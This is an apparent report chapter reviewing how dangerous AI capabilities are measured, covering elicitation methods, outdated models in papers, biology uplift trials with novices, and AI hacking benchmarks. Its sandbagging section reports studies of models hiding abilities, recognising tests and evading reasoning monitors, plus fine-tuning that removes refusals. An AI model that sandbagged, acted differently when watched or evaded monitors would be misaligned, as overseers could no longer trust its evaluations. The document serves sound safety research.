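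Other set-ups give the model more help. In one, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since its human testers had no such help. ARC Prize also reports that Tufa Labs won an early round of the foundation's competition with a small open-source model that played each game by writing and running code. The team later won the final with 72.56%, according to Faisal. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, but the conditions were different and competitors could design their software for this one kind of game.

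In a dangerous-capability evaluation, whether an attacker could get the same help matters more than where an ability comes from. Any programmer who pays to use OpenAI's models can turn on both settings, so an evaluation without them would underestimate the risk. A result that took specialists months of work on a custom tool would be relevant to what a state could do, but not to what an amateur could do.

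### Old models in new papers

Published research adds a further delay, because many papers test models that were already behind when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers and measured this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. For the 12,668 papers they could place on this scale, the median gap between the tested model and the best one available was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag has been growing by about 4 points a year.

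The size of the gap depends heavily on when we assume the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the audit could read gave the date of their tests. For papers without a date, the audit assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap is 14.84 points if we assume no delay and 3.83 if we assume a full year. Among 746 papers that did state a date, the median was 3.52. Those papers may be unusually careful in other ways, so they aren't a perfect guide to the rest, but the typical gap could easily be a third of the headline figure.

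Unreported settings are a problem even when the model is new. Only 2.2% of abstracts about reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on, and only 5.6% of full texts about models that can use tools disclosed whether the models had access to any. GPT-6 Astra's results show how much these settings can matter.

Several small handicaps can also combine into a large one. If nine settings each reduce a model's performance by 10%, and their effects are independent, the model keeps 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its original performance. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with a programming test on which a score of 80.8% falls to 9.9% after nine downgrades. They did not measure this drop directly, since the effects of six downgrades are estimates and the other three downgrades also involve switching to an older model.

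The audit warns that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A task that defeats an old model may also defeat the newest one. If outdated models were the main reason for negative conclusions, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The audit did not find this pattern. The models in papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

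### Testing for the worst case

A tester who reports that a model failed should be able to show how hard they tried to make it succeed. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides a checklist for this. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They find and fix gross failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help. They report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI also uses elicitation to estimate what attackers with different levels of skill and computing power could achieve.

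AISI's checklist also guards against data leakage, for example between the tasks researchers use to improve a model's performance and the ones they use to score it. Such leakage can make elicitation exaggerate an ability. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true success rate with each prompt is 50%. Chance will typically move each score by about 5 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 59%, but that prompt would average only about 50% on new questions.

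The checklist makes results easier to compare, but it cannot show how much ability remains undiscovered. Training the model for the dangerous task is a more demanding test. It is especially relevant if a developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because anyone can then train the model however they like.

OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing and then to do as well as possible on tasks in biology and computer security (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The retrained model still fell short of o3, an existing OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These findings contributed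 to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI probably had more skill and computing power than most of the people it was imitating, which makes this test much better evidence than prompting alone. But the company cannot take the weights back, so its conclusion also has to hold for training methods that nobody had invented in 2025.

Training can also teach a model a new skill instead of revealing one it already had. This hardly matters for an open-weight model, since attackers can teach it the same skill. But testing a model after such training could overestimate the risk if the model stays on its developer's servers, where outsiders have little or no ability to retrain it.

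### Can elicitation put a ceiling on risk?

However good these methods are, a better one may exist. Joshua Clymer, whose Redwood Research essay divides an evaluation into four steps, also worked out what would have to be true for a test result to still serve as an upper bound on the model's ability. The essay treats human attackers separately and holds the available tools fixed, which leaves the worry that the model itself might do better in real use than in the test.

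Clymer's argument for relying on prompts begins with the premise that testers can list the plausible ways in which a helpful-only model might underperform. Clymer names sandbagging, a lingering aversion to harmful tasks, and a tendency to imitate people when another approach would work better. Testers can't prove that such a list is complete. GPT-5's habit of addressing an absent user isn't on Clymer's list, and METR found it only by looking at the runs. The list also covers only the model's own behaviour, so testers have to rule out faults in the set-up separately. OpenAI was puzzled by its model's low score on ARC-AGI-3 until it looked closely at the software.

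The next premise is that helpful-only training removes most of the behaviours on the list. This is plausible for any habit that appears often during that training. If developers include some dangerous tasks, a general aversion to harm will appear in the model's responses to them, and training will reduce it. Clymer notes that removing refusals takes very few examples. But the same training would not correct a model that underperformed only on a few important evaluations.

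The argument therefore also depends on such selective sandbagging being unlikely. One kind of evidence for this would be that the model can't come up with the strategy. Another would be an ordinary pattern of results, in which the model's score fits the trend set by earlier models and it does better on easy questions than on hard ones.

An unremarkable pattern of answers is weak evidence that a model is showing its full ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which were trained to underperform under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Studying the models' answers did not help when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one.

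Testers also can no longer assume that models are unable to sandbag selectively, which is what Clymer believed when writing the essay. Newer models have at least one of the skills needed, the ability to tell a test from real use. Anthropic found internal signs of this awareness in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, according to remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*. Some of those signs appeared when the model had written nothing about being tested, so a tester who read only its output would have missed them.

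OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports related cases in which a model's written reasoning turns to how it will be graded or rewarded. It also warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The later card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), found more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

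A model can recognise a test without doing worse on it, and none of these findings establishes that a released model has hidden a dangerous ability. But they do make reassuring results harder to interpret. METR (2026) observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation, and warned that if future models misbehave much less, this may be because they have learned to evade detection. METR considers this impossible to check in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because checking requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

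If testers can't rule out sandbagging, they can try to remove it by training the model on the dangerous tasks. Clymer argues that this works if a model that would underperform in the test also underperforms in training, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behaviour.

Chance can determine whether the underperformance appears in training. In the essay's example, a developer randomly picks five of ten dangerous tasks for training and uses the other five for the test. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50% chance that the task never comes up in training. If it sandbags on three, the chance that none of them comes up is about 8%. Training is therefore likely to catch a model that hides many abilities. A model that hides only one may leave a conspicuous gap in its test results, but testers will notice the gap only if they know what results to expect.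 For a skill such as fooling a monitor, Clymer admits having no idea how well a model should do.

A model might also be able to distinguish its own writing from a person's. It could then copy human demonstrations faithfully in training and still underperform when it writes an answer itself. To prevent this, Clymer suggests mixing human and machine text unpredictably within the same demonstration.

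Penalising underperformance is difficult when a model is better than the people training it. If it learns from human demonstrations, training doesn't reward it for exceeding them, and if people grade its work, they must be able to tell a mediocre answer from the model's best. This problem has already arisen in ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, so human demonstrations would mostly have taught it to play worse. Where a computer can check the result, as with a game or a working program, developers can reward success directly, without expert demonstrations.

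The evidence that penalties change behaviour comes mainly from models that researchers deliberately handicapped. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover an ability completely, and sometimes also unlocked abilities hidden behind a different password. Rewarding successful attempts often worked too, although the researchers caution that training may be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations.

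*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) used a method of hiding abilities that is harder to undo. Better prompts could still recover the hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only further training could recover them on a programming task. In the auditing game, training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance.

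That training sometimes also improved the honest models, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a serious drawback for catching deceptive models but less of a problem for measuring what a model can do, because the score after training is the better estimate whether or not the model was sandbagging.

Training can still fail to remove sandbagging. A model that never tries a promising strategy in training can't be rewarded for it, although a supervisor who suspects this can tell it to try. Rare sandbagging is harder to correct. If a model underperforms on only one task in a thousand, that task may be the one that matters, but fixing the problem raises the model's average score by at most 0.1 points, so the training signal is very weak.

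Researchers trained all the models in these experiments to underperform, and a model that developed the habit by itself might respond differently. Clymer thinks that success with a few varied models trained to underperform might largely answer this objection, since there is also a theoretical reason to expect training to work. On current evidence, training a model on a task is a reasonable way to estimate the upper limit of its ability when experts can demonstrate the skill or software can grade it. It is much less reliable for skills that exceed those of human experts and that nobody can easily check. Experiments with hidden abilities can't show whether training works for these skills, because researchers can only confirm that they have recovered an ability if they already know the model has it.

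## What have biology trials found when models score above experts?

By 2025, language models were better than most virologists at answering written questions about laboratory work with viruses. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety worked with 57 virologists to develop the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 multiple-choice questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The questions are about working out why an experiment has failed and how to fix it. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, as Luca Righetti notes in a 2026 post for METR.

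The worry is that such a model could replace the expert adviser that an untrained attacker lacks. But the person who writes a test question has already noticed the problem, picked out the details that matter and described them in the right terms. A novice in a laboratory has to do all of that, then judge whether the model's answer is right and carry it out by hand. The volunteers in the study by Bean and colleagues had a similar problem when they described symptoms to chatbots that could diagnose complete written cases.

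Real laboratory results are also messier than those in most tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) points out that daily laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests built from images that scientists selected for their papers may leave out this ambiguity.

### Novices in a laboratory for eight weeks

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest trial of whether models help novices do physical laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The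 developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models, but none in laboratory techniques. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to decide which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

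The trial had five tasks. Three of them (growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed a core workflow that represents the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three.

Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference at all, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

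| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was statistically significant. Excluding people after randomisation can bias a comparison, but here the numbers excluded from the two groups were almost equal (13 and 12). People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

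After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than being ahead in 21 of 22 independent comparisons, because the same people took part in every step and a group that starts a task well will tend to stay ahead.

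### Too few successes to rule out an effect

Only nine people completed the core workflow, so one or two more successes would have changed the comparison between the groups. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group. If two more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18. The 95% confidence interval for the observed ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models preventing about three quarters of successes to models more than doubling them.

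The model group would have needed at least 13 successes, against the internet group's five, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, assuming rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They later calculated the trial's *power*, the chance that it would detect a real effect of a given size, using the 6.6% success rate they saw in the internet group. If models doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on the whole workflow, but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

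The result also depended on how chance distributed a few able people between the groups. If success at one core task had been unrelated to success at the others, the rates in the table would imply that about 2% of the model group and 1% of the internet group completed all three. The actual rates were several times higher, so the people who succeeded at one task must often have succeeded at the rest. (Part of the overlap is built in, because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus.)

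A much smaller earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), tested whether ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory could make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least as large in its favour about 26% of the time. Experts also advised anyone who was stuck, which may have hidden some of ChatGPT's benefit.

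Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should give up on statistical significance and instead record in detail where people get stuck and how they use the model. Their own observations are good evidence for the method. A version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. An average success rate would not have revealed that. But a developer deciding how much protection a model needs also has to know roughly how large the uplift is, which cannot be determined from a set of observations.

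They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a task that everyone can do leaves no room for improvement. Active Site's trial shows a drawback of this advice. When a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails even with AI, researchers need either many more participants or measures of partial progress.

### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Each forecast the percentage of novices who would complete the core workflow. The table gives the median answers:

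| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates, mainly because they greatly overestimated what novices could do with or without AI. They predicted the effect of the models better than the superforecasters did. Their medians imply that models would raise success by a third, close to the 40% increase in the trial's pooled estimate, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. With so few virologists, either difference between the groups could be due to chance.

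Before learning the trial's result, the forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% to a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. A small revision was reasonable because the trial only weakly constrains the size of the effect.

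The forecasters said they would respond more strongly to a positive result. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, their median risk estimate would rise to 0.7%. They did not expect such a result soon, and their median forecast for the success rate with models was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

### Larger gains on a computer

Models of the same generation helped novices far more when the whole task took place on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Those who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

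Ten of the novices had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They worked on written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without, so the researchers could compare each person's performance under both conditions. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, typically did one longer task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

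The 4.16-fold increase in accuracy doesn't show how good the novices became, because it could mean a rise from about 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%. Many of the questions required people to identify every correct statement in a list of four to ten, so a novice who understood most of a question could still get no credit. The largest gain on any single set of questions was also about fourfold, so 4.16 is hard to interpret as a simple average across the sets.

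Zhang and colleagues had scores on four of the question sets from experts who could use the internet but not models. Novices with models beat these experts on three of the four. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, so they were not working as they normally would on a hard problem.

Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so those novices would have done better by copying out the model's answers. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. Participants missed out on some of the models' ability because of how they asked questions or chose between answers.

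The study has weaknesses. Participants knew when they had access to a model, which may have affected their effort, and a few found questions online from two public tests. In one long task, the researchers gave every novice the scientific paper the problem was based on, which probably reduced the advantage of having a model.

None of these weaknesses is likely to account for a fourfold difference. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a similar finding. Non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds is less than 4.7 times the chance of success. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, for example, the share with models would be 54%,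 or 2.7 times as high.

Uplift therefore seems smaller in the laboratory than on computer-based tasks. The 95% interval for Active Site's pooled estimate has an upper bound of 2.62, just below the lower bound for the computer-based study. The comparison is rough because the studies had different participants and defined success differently, but both used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the gap.

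### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

One explanation is that novices lack *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people acquire through experience and find hard to put into words. A cook can follow a recipe exactly and still not know how the dough should feel. If this explanation is right, improving the written advice will not help novices much. If the problem was instead wrong advice, newer models could make a large difference.

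The trial provides some support for the first explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do a delicate task may teach more than reading about it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

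But some of the advice was also wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The reanalysis focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before starting the physical work. A person can make both choices entirely on a computer, so a language model should have helped most with these.

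In the original analysis, 60 people in the model group requested materials for this task and 56 requested the right ones. Only 12 produced the correct DNA, so most seemed to have failed in the hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues then read the participants' laboratory notebooks and found that many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method.

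That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original count implied a success rate of 21% (12 of 56) for people who had started with the right materials. The notebooks show that a large share of the failures happened before hand skills could matter. The UK AI Security Institute had seen a related weakness in its own tests, where models could find genetic sequences online but struggled to put them together in the right order.

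If correct advice had allowed all 60 people to succeed at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group (32%) would have completed the DNA task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know whether the others would have failed anyway.

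They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and cope better with badly written questions. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but it is based on testing the models' advice, not on watching new novices follow it, and 17 of the 29 people who already had a workable plan still failed.

SecureBio has also challenged the importance of tacit knowledge more generally. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience.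 They think the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, so biosecurity specialists rely too much on novices' inexperience as a barrier.

Those who argue that the basics are easy point to the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and to the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in biological engineering. But most of those students had teachers and classmates to correct them, and a lone attacker might not. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, still counts limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts.

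Active Site's results partly support each side. Specialists had thought people learned to grow cells from a mentor, yet 55% of the novices managed it with only the internet. More than 80% of both groups failed to assemble the DNA or produce the virus. Much of the disagreement is about which skills an attacker would need, and the trial cannot settle that question.

### How a trial can miss what a model can do

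A trial with real people is more realistic than a written test, but it can still understate the danger. Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site study, explains in the post for METR that a trial measures both what the model can do and how well the participants use it. Many people may be slow to learn to use a model well. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it.

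Suppose a model raises the success rate from 5% to 25% for people who use it expertly, but only one participant in five learns to do so and the rest stay at 5%. The average success rate would then be 9% (one fifth of 25% plus four fifths of 5%). A trial of this size would probably find no significant effect, although a determined attacker might well be one of the people who learn to use the model expertly.

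No direct evidence shows that poor use of the models explains the trial's result. People who used models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but this is hard to interpret because people who were struggling may have asked for more help. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. It has not published the data, and persistent people might both ask more questions and do better work.

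Another problem is that AI systems can improve during a trial or after it. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants got GPT-5 only on 7 August, about two weeks before the end. After a model is released, other people can also spend months building tools that make it easier to use, as happened with the scaffolds that programmers use. A trial of the model alone would miss the effect of these tools.

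Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, split the workflow into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show that novices could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project alone, and that the results should not be used as a worst-case estimate. Righetti thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of models in the real world.

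### Trained biologists and newer models

All of the laboratory trials so far have tested novices, and no published trial appears to measure how much models help trained biologists. Experts have less to learn from a model, but they can recognise bad advice and ask better questions. The same proportional improvement is also a larger absolute gain for someone who is already good. If a model multiplies the chance of success by 1.4, a novice who starts at 5% gains two percentage points and an expert who starts at 50% gains 20.

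*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that models might also help experts in a neighbouring field fill gaps in their knowledge. Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and when a team is trying to do something new, there is no established procedure to judge its success against. Research that could help an attacker also needs stricter oversight.

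The available evidence on experts is indirect. OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a routine laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments, which raised the procedure's efficiency 79-fold. This shows that a model can contribute a useful idea to real laboratory work, but it does not measure uplift, because no comparison group of scientists tried to improve the procedure without GPT-5. The benefits at the bench seem to be smaller in ordinary research. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

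Newer trials with people have not yet filled the gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small study in which novices wrote plans for a dangerous biological task, some with help from an early version of Reflection's Beam model and others with help from a rival model, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Because both groups used a model, the study can suggest whether Beam is more dangerous than Kimi K3 but not how much either model adds to an internet search. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

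OpenAI also had two experts in pandemic science test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would volunteer dangerous ideas, according to safety documentation excerpted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). They judged that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. But they had instructions to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, so their verdict is weak evidence of what an expert could get from it with more effort.

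The same documentation includes a test of GPT-6.2 Astra by Sequitur Research that used no novice. The model had to run several weeks of laboratory work in simulation, including designing the experiment, operating the instruments and recovering from mistakes, with no human guidance after the start. If models could do this with real equipment, an attacker's lack of manual skill would matter much less. However, the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced laboratory, which few amateurs could use.

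## Have tests and reports of AI hacking been too high or too low?

Tests and reports of AI hacking have been both too high and too low, sometimes within months of each other. Hacking takes place mostly on a computer, so a model with the right tools can do the work itself, without relying on the manual skills that novices lacked in the biology trials. Success is also easy to check, because a tester can set up a machine with a known weakness and see whether the model gets in. Even so, some tests since 2024 have found only a fraction of what models could do, and some widely repeated reports have credited AI with attacks in which it played little or no part.

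### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) tested an agent built on GPT-4 on 15 publicly known software flaws. When the agent had the official description of each flaw, it exploited 87% of them. GPT-3.5, several open models and two standard scanning programs exploited none. Without the descriptions, the GPT-4 agent exploited 7%.

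Those rates amount to 13 successes and 1 success out of 15 flaws. The 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 15 runs from about 60% to 98%, and it assumes a random sample, but the researchers chose the flaws themselves. The security researcher Chris Rohlf also objected that working attacks on most of these flaws were easy to find online and that the agent could search the web, so it may have been adapting other people's code. Outsiders could not easily check this because the researchers kept their prompts private at OpenAI's request.

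The 87% is relevant to a criminal who reads about a flaw and wants to attack organisations that have not yet fixed it, but the 7% is the better guide for a criminal looking for a new flaw. Fang and colleagues gave both figures in their abstract, so readers had evidence from the start against interpreting the 87% broadly. Even so, the 87% is often quoted without this context. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports it without the sample size or the 7%. The survey also describes a follow-up in which the same group used teams of agents to exploit unpublished flaws.

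### Better tools, higher scores

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, showed how far a test could also underestimate AI hacking ability. Language models had done badly on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark Meta had recently released, and Meta had concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence in their present state. Glazunov and Brand thought the benchmark was unrealistically hard. It showed the model a whole program and asked for a single input that would make the program fail, but didn't let the model write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss.

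Their own system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, read the code piece by piece, run calculations and watch the program as it ran. It also checked each answer automatically, so the model could make several independent attempts. GPT-4 Turbo's scores on one of the two groups of tasks, where 1.00 is a perfect score, separate the effect of the tools from that of the extra attempts:

| | One attempt | Twenty attempts |
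|---|---|---|
| Meta's set-up | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Google described the improvement as up to twentyfold, a figure that compares Naptime's perfect score with the 0.05 that Meta had originally published. With one attempt each, the tools multiplied the score by about 35, and with twenty attempts each, by five. A weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gained almost nothing from the tools (0.19 to 0.21 with twenty attempts). Neither set-up had told the models to look for a security flaw, and adding one sentence telling them to do so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72.

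On the second group of tasks, the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. When Glazunov and Brand reviewed the answers, they noticed that many tasks had a much easier solution that Meta had not intended. With that shortcut removed, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The benchmark had therefore understated the models' abilities by withholding tools, though the unintended shortcut had also inflated their scores.

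Despite the higher scores, Glazunov and Brand reached a practical conclusion fairly close to Meta's. They thought models still needed substantial progress before they could affect a security researcher's daily work. A benchmark always contains a flaw to find, whereas much of a researcher's skill lies in knowing where to look.

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, December 2024), from the non-profit Palisade Research, reported a similar jump with less engineering. The test was InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 "capture the flag" puzzles at high-school level, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. Google DeepMind had reported 29% on it with Gemini 1.0, the benchmark's creators 40% with GPT-4, and another team 72% with a more elaborate agent. Palisade's agent solved 95% (81 of 85). It wrote down a thought before each action, made a plan partway through,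 had common security programs installed, and got five attempts at each puzzle.

Some of that jump comes from which puzzles the teams counted. Palisade left out 15, most of which depended on web pages that were no longer available. If the team with 72% failed all 15, its rate on the remaining 85 would be 85%. The teams also used different models. A fairer comparison uses GPT-4o in both set-ups. It solved 43 of the 85 puzzles in the original set-up with ten attempts at each, and 79 in Palisade's with five.

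The researchers also worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so they told the agent to submit answers without solving the puzzles. It got nine right, although seven of those were simple enough to work out on the spot. Dropping all nine would still leave at least 72 successes out of 76, or about 95%. Memory could still have helped in subtler ways, and Turtayev and colleagues say the experiment did not resolve their concern.

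The models used in both projects are now obsolete, and the puzzles no longer challenge a good agent. But the projects still show that scores in 2024 were often low because a few weeks of engineering work had not been done (see "How far can tests understate what a model can do?" for the reasons).

### Two ransomware stories

The best-known errors of 2025 were exaggerations about ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. In April, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that 80% of ransomware attacks were "AI-driven". Two of its four authors worked at MIT's business school and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

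The paper attributed 80.83% of recorded attacks to groups it described as using AI. This count includes every attack by those groups, however little they used AI. If one gang carried out 800 of 1,000 attacks and once used a chatbot to edit a ransom note, the method would give 80%, even though none of the attacks depended on AI.

Security specialists criticized the paper that autumn. Marcus Hutchins said its methods had made him laugh, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Kevin Beaumont pointed to records from companies that investigate break-ins, which show intruders using stolen passwords and unpatched devices. MIT removed the paper from its website and said a revised version was coming, according to Techzine's *Report on AI driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

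Beaumont went further and wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing" (quoted in *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*). His evidence does not support that either, because records of how intruders got in do not show whether a model helped write their software or threats. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* also reports that criminals were already using AI in extortion attacks. There was no good evidence for the 80% figure, but nobody had measured the true share.

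PromptLock, the program in that headline, was the other false alarm. On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered "the first AI-powered ransomware", a program that used a freely available language model to write its own malicious code as it ran. Within days, researchers at New York University got in touch to say they had built it to study whether a model could carry out a whole ransomware attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

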